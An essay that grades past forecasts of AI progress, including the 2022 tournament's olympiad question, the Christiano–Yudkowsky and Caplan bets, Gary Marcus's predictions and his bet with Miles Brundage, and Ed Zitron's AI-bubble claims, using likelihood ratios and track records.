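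Some forecasters thought that making models bigger would stop working and that AGI would need a new breakthrough. Many researchers agreed in 2022, and it was a sensible reason to expect AGI to take a long time. It was a weaker reason to expect low test scores, because a program can do very well on MMLU without being able to do most of what people do.

The argument about money had a correct premise. One team noted that if spending on the largest training runs kept growing as it had up to 2018, a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. Spending did grow more slowly than that. But AI progress didn't depend on that trend, and it continued as developers also found better algorithms and better ways to train.

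Other arguments were true of many jobs but not of mathematics. A team wrote that most human behavior "is not yet digitized", so models would lack examples to learn from. Mathematicians, however, have been writing down problems and solutions for centuries. Another team drew a lesson from driverless cars, where the first 90 percent of the problem had taken about 10 percent of the work. That fits Brooks's experience with cars very well, but a car that fails one time in six is useless, while a contestant who solves five olympiad problems out of six can win gold. (One team also suggested that we might be living in a simulation whose operators would block full AI, which would be hard to fit into any scorecard.)

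If forecasters based the olympiad forecast on reasons like these, they wrongly assumed that obstacles to AGI are also obstacles to passing exams. That mistake is fairly easy to see now, but they could have caught it in 2022 by asking whether each obstacle would stop a machine from solving five particular problems.

The superforecasters were right to have doubts, but a probability of 2.3 percent is a much stronger claim, implying that they would be wrong less than once in forty such forecasts. OpenAI had announced early in 2022 that a program could solve some formal math problems, and no argument in the rationales comes close to ruling out rapid improvement within three years. A forecast of around 10 percent would have been much easier to defend.

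Forecasters' answers also suggest that they hadn't thought their AI views through. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and a 3 percent chance that it would before 2100. The second can't be less likely than the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The AI experts did worse, with 15 percent for 2070 and 5 percent for 2100. A grader can find this kind of mistake without waiting for any outcome.

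Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. If so, a team's rationale may list good arguments that had little influence on anyone's forecast.

### What the experts foresaw

The arguments for faster progress also varied in quality. The best was the scaling hypothesis, that AI needed only larger models trained with more data and computing power, not further theoretical breakthroughs. Teams also mentioned Gato, a single DeepMind program that could do many different tasks. Some thought quantum computers might speed up progress, but these played no part in the results of the next three years. Others deferred to people who had predicted early dates, including Kurzweil, whom the skeptics were citing as a warning.

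The olympiad result came only partly from scaling. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model scored 35 out of 42 points under the contestants' rules, writing its proofs in ordinary language without tools or the internet. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and is rewarded for good answers, and more computing time for each problem. None of the arguments for fast progress that Hadshar lists describes this combination.

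The experts' own forecast also suggests that they didn't foresee the result, since anyone who had foreseen how a machine would win gold by 2025 would have put the chance well above 8.6 percent. They seem mainly to have given surprises a higher probability. That was wise, given how often the field had surprised them, but it isn't the same as knowing what would happen. The group figure could also hide one or two people who did know.

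A separate contest gives better evidence that expertise helped. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters guessed much too low at first, including on the MATH benchmark. By the second year the AI experts had improved, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. Both groups had seen the same evidence of their errors, so the experts probably understood better what it meant.

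### Christiano and Yudkowsky on olympiad gold

Two well-known writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had made numerical forecasts about the olympiad before the tournament began. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly gradually, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. After a long argument in November 2021, they looked for a prediction they could test. Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives an 8 percent chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent.

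They also settled in advance how much the result would count as evidence. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure if he wanted more credit for a gold, and then treated his forecast as a flat 16 percent. A gold would give a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, while no gold would give a ratio of 0.92/0.84, or only about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. A skeptic who gives a low probability to something most people also think unlikely gains very little from being right.

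Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable for others to barely update. He believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16 percent. One commenter reported betting the price in a new prediction market on the question down from 58 percent to 40 percent. Play-money markets can be erratic at first, but those traders were far closer to the outcome than the superforecasters were months later.

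The companies announced their golds in July 2025, but it is debatable whether the bet's terms were met. In comments on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025". Christiano had been forecasting an AI built before the olympiad took place, and hoped the bet would use that condition. Yudkowsky clearly won if the deadline was the end of 2025, but under Christiano's condition the result depends on when the companies finished building their models, which outsiders can't easily check.

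Christiano's reasoning was surprisingly good. He raised his estimate of the chance of gold from 4 to 8 percent after looking at past olympiad papers and medal cutoffs. He noticed that contestants can sometimes win gold by solving only four or five problems, and that some problems are easy for machines. With four tries, he thought, most of the chance of gold came from one of the papers happening to be easy. He even described a company winning silver and trying again the following year.

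That is roughly what happened. Google DeepMind (2024) announced a silver-level result in July 2024. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems out of six, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the research group argues that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, so the companies were somewhat lucky with the paper. Neither model solved the sixth problem, the hardest under Christiano's rule, and he had given only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. (Google DeepMind's 2024 system had solved a problem that almost every contestant missed, but it took longer than the rules allow, and Christiano's rule picked a different problem that year.)

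The result favors Yudkowsky's probability over Christiano's by a factor of two, but it gives little support to his reasons, because a silver followed by a gold looks more like steady improvement than a sudden jump. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, at 16 percent. He deserves credit mainly for being less confident than Christiano about what AI couldn't do in four years. Looking back after the gold, one commenter had "lost track" of which underlying views had produced the disagreement, which is a reason to be cautious about settling a large argument with one small bet.

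### Caplan's exam bet

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets in Luu's study, relied on the outside view more openly than anyone in the tournament. After the 2016 American election, Caplan (2016) reported winning three more bets, in each of which he had bet that something would not happen, and called his public record "perfect".

Caplan's opponents sometimes had bad luck, but at least one could have won a bet by luck. The economist David Henderson bet that college enrollment would fall, because students had other ways to get credentials and were wary of debt. In Henderson (2022), *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, he acknowledged that the pandemic's campus closures could have won him the bet. He would then have been right for a reason neither of them had in mind.

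In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 at even odds that no AI would do well on his exams by January 30, 2029. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett would choose the AI, and Caplan would grade it like a student on his six most recent midterms. Barnett would win if it got an A on at least five. Barnett could appeal to another economist if the grading seemed unfair.

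Caplan's main reason was that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95 percent of the time. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure. Even if it is correct, a technology can fall far short of what its fans promise and still pass an undergraduate exam. To bet on the midterms, Caplan needed to know how often programs that get a D improve to an A within six years.

About three months later, OpenAI released GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that base rates had "clearly failed" him. He would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an even chance of an A and the exams were independent, the chance of at least five As in six would be 7/64, or 11 percent. His expectations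 therefore implied a chance of winning close to 90 percent. He now put it at 10 to 15 percent.

Caplan handled the setback well. He published the result at once, although he didn't concede the bet. He also considered whether GPT-4 had been trained on the answers he posted on his blog. Friends assured him that it hadn't, and a new exam later that year was a better test. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, when 50 was enough for an A. The bet runs until 2029, but the models of 2026 are so much stronger than GPT-4 that he will almost certainly lose.

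Before making this bet, Barnett had joined Tamay Besiroglu in offering even odds that AI would progress slowly, on terms listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. They would lose if AI reached two or more milestones before 2026, such as scoring above 80 percent on every MMLU subject or above 90 percent on MATH. Barnett later said that his timelines had been "simply too long", and that he hadn't noticed he would lose if existing trends merely continued. Extending the trend also beat the individual forecasters in the tournament.

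### When to trust a good record

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that skill at forecasting one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to another. A forecasting record is most useful when the new questions resemble the ones that produced it, and what matters is how often large changes happen and whether the method has ever predicted one.

Someone who bets against 23 dramatic claims, each with a 5 percent chance of coming true, has a 31 percent chance of winning every bet, even if they know nothing about the subjects. Caplan probably chose his bets with more care than that, but Luu's objection still applies, because a record of saying no contains no example of the forecaster predicting a big change.

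The superforecasters' record was better evidence of skill than a record of always saying no, since people who did that scored badly in their earlier tournaments. But it came mostly from politics and economics, where forecasters can learn from the long histories of governments and prices. In 2022, a careful reader should have given their AI forecasts some weight, but not enough to overrule people who knew the subject. After the first results from Steinhardt's contest, the reader should have given those forecasts less weight.

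A record of forecasting AI soon becomes better evidence than an older record from another field, and forecasters seem to be getting better at predicting AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, it was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters who gave reasons had ignored the trend and said only that the test was hard. Others had made the sensible but mistaken assumption that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

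The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of 339 experts, together with superforecasters and members of the public. On one question, the superforecasters expect faster progress than the other two groups do. Their median forecast is that AI will beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. The superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes in 2022, or they may see AI's progress more clearly in forecasting, the one field where they are the specialists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returns to a question from the panel's first round in 2025, which should make it easier to see who changes their mind and when.

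The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and AI experts put it at 9 percent. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favor if he has, and about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favor if he hasn't.

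## Gary Marcus on the limits of language models

The superforecasters' teams gave so many reasons for doubting AI that it is hard to tell which ones shaped their forecasts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has relied mainly on one. He thinks a neural network trained to predict text learns how people use words but doesn't form a stable model of the world. He therefore expects such networks to keep making errors of fact and reasoning however large they get, and he doesn't expect scaling alone to produce general intelligence. Because Marcus has published his argument and many dated predictions, a grader can check whether the predictions came true and whether the argument explains why.

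### From GPT-2 to the "wall"

*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-2 by giving it short passages to continue. In one, someone drops their clothes off at the dry cleaner's, hasn't picked them up yet, and asks where they are. GPT-2 answered, "at my mom's house." In another, there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but neither fit the situation described. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 had "a model of word usage, not a model of ideas", and argued that a system needs an internal record of where things are and a way to update it as the story goes on.

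He also described his 1998 experiment in which a small neural network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it typically outputs 1110, whereas people see the rule after a few examples. The network fails because the unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training, so it never learned to copy. This weakness is real in that type of network, but the example doesn't carry over directly to language models, which apply the same weights at every position in a text.

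Marcus concluded that AI systems without detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". He recommended hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Symbol manipulation means applying explicit rules to variables, as algebra and ordinary software do.

Later in 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, tried similar passages on GPT-3. In one passage from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." It also had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, and it answered the dry-cleaning question with "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis thought that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit". OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of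 tests for them. They published the complete list so that readers could check that they hadn't picked only the worst answers.

Marcus questioned scaling in a 2022 essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, had found that language models improve in a regular way as they get more data. Marcus objected that they had measured how well models predict words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that such "scaling laws" are only observations and might stop holding. He thought the field might already be near diminishing returns, because recent research had found that larger models were improving less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a 2021 contest at NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a program built purely on symbol manipulation beat the best deep-learning entries by 3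 to 1.

Marcus had already written in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a "wall." OpenAI released ChatGPT less than nine months after the Nautilus essay, and GPT-4 about a year after it.

### Two nearly perfect scores

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions about the rest of the year. At the start of 2025, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He also reviewed some older predictions and admitted several misses. He said he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, who had just valued OpenAI at more than $150 billion, and that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared.

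Marcus then made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence: 17 high, six medium and two low. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Sorting them in advance was good practice, but that score leaves out the eight he was less sure about. Those included some of the most interesting ones, such as his medium-confidence prediction that neurosymbolic AI would become much more prominent.

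If "high confidence" means about 95 percent, a well-calibrated forecaster should get about 16 of the 17 predictions right, so the score is consistent with good calibration. But it shows little skill, because nine of the 17 predictions were that something would "continue", such as hallucinations (a model's confident false statements), copyright lawsuits and light American regulation. Someone who always predicted no change would have got nearly all of those nine right.

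Some people did predict dramatic change, though. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's forecasts, found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI, but noted that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make such forecasts. Marcus did better than the loudest boosters, but that is a fairly easy test, as it was for Brooks against the carmakers.

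His predictions for 2026 included no AGI that year or the next, and household robots that would be "all demo and very little product". He also warned that he expected to do worse than in 2025 because researchers were trying a wider range of ideas, and few forecasters give such a warning in advance.

### Habryka's inversion test

Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, to critique his perfect score for 2024. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better. Comparing the two is a useful check on vague predictions, because a phrase like "modest profits" can sound right until you see the alternative. Allowing partial credit, Habryka gave Marcus 3.25 out of 7, though he thought 4 or possibly even 5 was defensible.

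Four of the seven show how the test works:

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's inversion | Which fits 2024 better | What informed people expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than seven, or more than ten | The inversion | Estimates varied widely |
| No massive advance: no GPT-5, or a disappointing one | A massive advance | The prediction about GPT-5, the inversion about progress | GPT-5 by the end of the year |
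| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | The prediction | Probably the same as Marcus |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or some of the fastest ever | Too early to say | Wide experimentation, with uncertain results |

Habryka counted more than 20 models at GPT-4's level, from over ten companies. Marcus objected that hardly any existed when he made his prediction, and that people were surprised to hear they would become common. But others who had followed chip production had expected dozens since mid-2023. Marcus would have been correct if he had predicted "at least seven." His prediction was closer than those of the people he was arguing with, but not as close as those of the best-informed people.

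Marcus's boldest prediction was that GPT-5 wouldn't come out in 2024. He was right, though in January a prediction market had put the chance of a release that year at 76 percent. If Marcus was 80 percent sure, the likelihood ratio in his favor is 0.80/0.24, or about 3.3. But he had also predicted no massive advance of any kind, and in late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering and were much better at mathematics and programming. Habryka gave Marcus nothing for this prediction, which seems too harsh. Half marks would be fairer, although the half he got wrong matters more because his argument is about what the technology can do rather than what OpenAI calls its products.

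On hallucinations Marcus was clearly right, but he took little risk, since few people expected a complete fix within ten months.

The prediction about corporate adoption exposes a weakness in Habryka's method. A prediction and its inversion should together cover every possibility, but many levels of adoption fall between "modest" and "some of the fastest ever", so the choice of words can decide the verdict. Habryka called the prediction extremely false because companies everywhere were trying to use AI. Marcus answered that trying AI isn't the same as adopting it. According to surveys, American firms' use of AI was growing by more than 70 percent a year, but nobody could know by December how much of it would last.

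Inverting a prediction also doesn't show how surprising it was. The predictions about GPT-5 and hallucinations each get a mark for being true, but only the one about GPT-5 went against what most informed people expected. A grader therefore needs both the third and last columns of the table.

### What held and what didn't

Marcus's prediction that language models would stay unreliable has held. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) still wrote that people usually have abilities that machines lack, including not making things up. But a prediction that hallucinations will "continue" comes true whether a model invents one fact in ten or one in ten thousand. Forecasting the error rate on a fixed set of questions would have tested his argument much better.

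Marcus's prediction of no AGI was correct for 2024 and 2025 on nearly any definition, but for 2026 the definition matters more. In September Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a strict definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. In June 2026 the panel's median date for this was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). By that standard Marcus's prediction is right for 2026, but it was also very safe.

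Current models no longer fail on most of his specific examples, such as the frogs on a log or the clothes at the dry cleaner's. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning on its own still struggled even with arithmetic. Early in 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October OpenAI released 722 articles of new mathematical results, which took its models about three hours each on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

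Marcus's claims about poor economics are still undecided. He was wrong to doubt that investors would keep paying, but whether they will get their money back is still open and belongs to a separate argument about a financial bubble. In any case, weak profits would be poor evidence about whether language models have world models, because a product's profits depend on its running costs and its customers' tolerance for errors as well as its reliability.

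### What the argument predicted

Marcus argues that reliable reasoning requires an internal model of the world, and that learning to predict text won't give a network such a model. If both premises are true, larger networks trained on text should keep failing at questions like the one about the dry cleaner's, including ones that nobody has published.

GPT-3's failures fitted this explanation well, but they also fitted another one available at the time. The model was built to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may be false or absurd. Douglas Summers-Stay, the colleague who ran the tests, compared it to an improv actor who never breaks character. When Marcus and Davis rewrote the juice question as a quiz about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That was a good reason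 not to rely on GPT-3, but the correct answer suggested that some of the relevant knowledge was already in the network.

The two explanations led to different predictions. If GPT-3 mainly needed to be taught to answer questions instead of continuing stories, further training should remove many of the failures without adding symbolic parts. Companies trained later models on good answers and on people's ratings, and failures like these became much rarer.

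Companies could have fixed only the published examples, in which case models should still fail on similar questions. *2025 in AI predictions* records a prediction of this kind that Jessica Taylor made in 2023, about a puzzle that asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. She wouldn't have been surprised if models could solve that exact puzzle by 2025, but she thought they would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. It also records that she marked the prediction false, saying that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

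As a rough calculation, suppose a grader in 2020 gave large text-trained networks a 10 percent chance of handling everyday questions like these by 2026 if Marcus's explanation was right, and a 70 percent chance if the failures came from size, wording and training. The networks' success then counts against his explanation by a likelihood ratio of 7. The grader should apply that ratio only once, however many of the old examples now work, because the same improvements fixed most of them.

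At least one of the premises therefore seems to be wrong. Networks may have learned internal models of the world from text, in which case Marcus was right that they needed such models but wrong about how they could get them. Or they may not need such models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning favored an explanation like the first. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, published in Noema, they replied to Marcus that networks can learn to reason with symbols by themselves.

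Marcus could still say that nobody has tested his claim cleanly, because companies now also train their leading models on images and through reinforcement learning. His claim might still be true of networks that only predict text, but it would then apply to hardly any of the systems people use.

### Tools and symbolic parts

Marcus replies that AI improved by becoming neurosymbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, published in April 2026, he discussed the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found a 3,167-line component full of explicit if-then rules, with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In a post that May, Marcus (2026) described the spread of such tools as "absolute vindication".

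Marcus deserves credit for predicting that companies would combine deep learning with symbol manipulation. *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) says in its subtitle that AI will need both. The 2022 essay, despite its title, also recommends hybrids and counts the Go program AlphaGo as one, because it combined deep learning with a search through possible moves. Prominent researchers disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton had called further investment in symbol manipulation "a huge mistake", and Scientific American quotes LeCun as calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning.

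How much credit Marcus deserves for this prediction depends on what counts as a hybrid. Every AI product runs inside ordinary software full of if-then rules, so the prediction could hardly have failed on a loose definition. In 2020 Marcus proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would examine a successful network to see whether its parts correspond to the parts of a symbol system, such as variables and the operations on them. A perfect match would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks, and no match at all would be "a defeat for symbol-manipulation". He deserves much credit for saying what would count against him, but he didn't say how to grade a partial match, which seems the most likely result.

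Finding rules inside Claude Code also doesn't show that the rules are why it performs well. To find out, you'd have to change the rules while keeping the network the same, or the other way round. AGI Society reports a roughly similar comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents explore unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. With different connecting software, which saved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 percent. So the software around a network can matter enormously. But this software only preserved what the network had already worked out, so the result is weak evidence for symbolic reasoning.

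OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model is harder for Marcus to explain because it wrote its proofs in the contest without any tools, though symbolic programs may have checked its answers during training.

Marcus makes a narrower and stronger case about mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. Few other fields have anything similar. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that such checking would help mathematics more than other subjects.

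A month earlier, Marcus had been less certain about OpenAI's 722 articles. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system behind them could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. That was reasonable, since OpenAI had published no failure rate. If automated checking explains the result, AI should progress more slowly where no program can check the answers. That prediction would be easier to disprove than a claim about hybrids in general.

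### The bet with Miles Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms in their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

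At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. Marcus's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks Brundage's chance is lower than that, so Marcus's acceptance tells us very little about what he believes. Marcus and Brundage warn readers about this. An early forecast by 54 people on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance.

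Judges whom both men accept will decide, with broad discretion. A system may be partly tailored to a task, at a cost of roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The bet leaves out robotics. The judges haven't ruled on any of the tasks, so the verdicts here are estimates:

| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Undecided |
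| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Undecided |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close, judging by ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Undecided |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Undecided, because "bug-free" is very strict |
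| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not met |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not met |
| Make Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a program can check | Probably met |

In September 2026 Marcus put the number of solved tasks at "approximately zero". That looks too low even for September, before the mathematical results of October and November. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, AI may already have been able to pass the novel-reading task by the end of 2025. The proof task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. AI now has to convert 20 papers out of 20, but only papers that build on mathematics that is already in the formal libraries or could easily be added to them. For the discovery task, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts and whether Alpöge's months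 of guidance were too much human help.

Brundage can lose at most two tasks and still win, so AI must manage at least one of the Pulitzer-caliber books, the Oscar-caliber screenplays and the Nobel-caliber discoveries. One reader commented that hardly any people can do these things and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. If AI did everything on the list except these three, Marcus would win, although he had argued that AI would have trouble with ordinary things such as keeping track of a plot.

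The bet is a fairly informative test of forecasts. If Marcus wins, the likelihood ratio is at least 83/9, or about 9, in favor of the Metaculus forecasters over Brundage. If Brundage wins, it is at least 91/17, or about 5, in his favor. The bet is a much weaker test of Marcus's reasons, because its terms allow tools and symbolic parts, so Brundage could win with the kind of hybrid system that Marcus recommends.

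The specific tasks that AI passes would be better evidence about those reasons than the number it passes. Programs can check a proof, look up a legal citation and run tests on code, but none can reliably tell whether a biography is engaging or whether someone has understood a joke in a film. If AI passes the tasks that programs can check and fails the others, that will support Marcus's narrower claim about checking. If AI also follows new films and writes accurate biographies of people it has only just read about, it will be very hard to maintain that AI has no stable model of the world.

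## Ed Zitron and forecasts of an AI crash

Marcus's doubts about AI's profits are part of a larger argument over whether the industry is a financial bubble. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has been predicting a much worse crash since 2024. If it comes, many people will say he was right. Nobody knows yet whether it will, so his reasoning can be graded now without hindsight.

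### Zitron's case

In September 2024 Zitron wrote that a "subprime AI crisis" was developing. In a passage quoted in Gerald Bostock's *The Subprime AI Crisis* (2024), he argued that companies were selling AI far too cheaply, and that even loyal business customers would leave when prices rose. Zitron's *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* (2026) claims that every AI service still loses money.

Zitron's later newsletters focus on who pays the AI companies. In *Concentration Risk*, from September 2026, he cites data from the financial technology company Ramp, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic get 80 percent of their business revenue from 1 percent of their business customers. Many of those customers are AI startups that pay with investors' money and charge their own users less than the service costs. Zitron compares them to people who got mortgages before 2008 without proof of income. He admits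 that the data leave out giants such as Microsoft and the major banks, the customers best able to pay from their own profits.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to buy more than $1.3 trillion of computing power, apparently under contracts that make them pay whether or not they use it. Zitron expects at least $200 billion of this to come due in 2027. He compares these contracts to subprime mortgages with a low interest rate for the first two years. In 2007 the rate on a typical mortgage of this kind rose from 7 to 9.5 percent, which raised the monthly payment by at least a quarter. More borrowers stopped paying as the year went on.

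He estimates that the two companies must grow about tenfold in three years to afford all this, or slightly more than double every year. 財經會議圈's *大空頭1.5萬字長文引爭論*, a Chinese summary of an essay he published in July 2026, puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 was $30 billion, which would be fast enough. But revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to only about $6.7 billion in the second, and at that rate it would not quite double in a year. The commitments therefore look very risky, but Zitron's figures don't show that the companies can't meet them.

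Zitron also objects to circular financing, in which suppliers give their customers the money to buy from them. Amazon and Google agreed to put up to $115 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and both labs rent computing power from them. In *Don't Look Up*, Zitron combines bank analysts' estimates and concludes that the two labs supply at least 70 percent of the AI revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He adds that the labs had to raise $217 billion in the first half of 2026 to cover about $100 billion of computing that year. "Had to" is too strong, because much of the money was presumably for later years. In his July essay, Zitron expected OpenAI to use up only about $17 billion of cash in 2026.

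The weakest part of Zitron's case is his claim that AI has stopped getting much better. In 2024 he saw no sign that transformers could do "significantly more" than they already did, according to a list of his statements by the forum user simianwords. In mid-2026, his *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* still described AI as mostly doing "exactly what it was doing at the beginning", with refinements, and called hallucinations mathematically certain. Even if some hallucinations are certain, they can become much rarer. An OpenAI language model also won gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025, which no language model of 2024 could have done.

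In December 2025, in *How the AI Bubble Bursts in 2026*, Zitron also called 2026 the year "when everything begins to collapse", because he expected OpenAI, data centers and their lenders to run short of cash soon. The fall in share prices in autumn 2026 arguably fits that date, though "begins to collapse" could describe many bad years. The cash shortage did not come when he predicted, since OpenAI announced in March that it had raised $122 billion. By September he expected the big bills in 2027.

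### Luu's review

Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's record in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) and found the predictions generally wrong. Luu examined one example at length. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google, Microsoft and the rest no longer knew how to grow, so they were desperately pushing AI into everything. Their revenues, in billions of dollars, were:

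| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in the first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 135 | 165 | 201 | 30 percent |
| Alphabet (Google) | 307 | 350 | 403 | 23 percent |
| Microsoft | 228 | 262 | 305 | 18 percent |

Zitron's evidence about Meta was an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, although most other estimates showed it gaining them. He also blamed a Google executive for making search worse to raise revenue. Luu, who used to work at Google, agrees that search has serious problems but points out that putting revenue first brings in more money, at least for some years. Google also had YouTube and its cloud business to grow.

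Alphabet's growth had fallen from over 40 percent in 2021 to about 10 percent in each of the next two years, and Meta's revenue had shrunk slightly in 2022, which gave Zitron some support. But both companies were growing faster again by the time he gave the talk. Zitron now says that AI has added to the cloud companies' growth only through what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing. He can't defend his claim about Meta that way, because Meta makes its money from advertising.

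Google had forecast that its Gemini app would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called this "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named the chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu takes some of Zitron's statements to imply at least 99.9999 percent confidence, which seems too literal a reading of an insult. Even if Zitron meant only that Google had a 5 percent chance, his Brier score for this forecast is 0.90, close to the worst possible.

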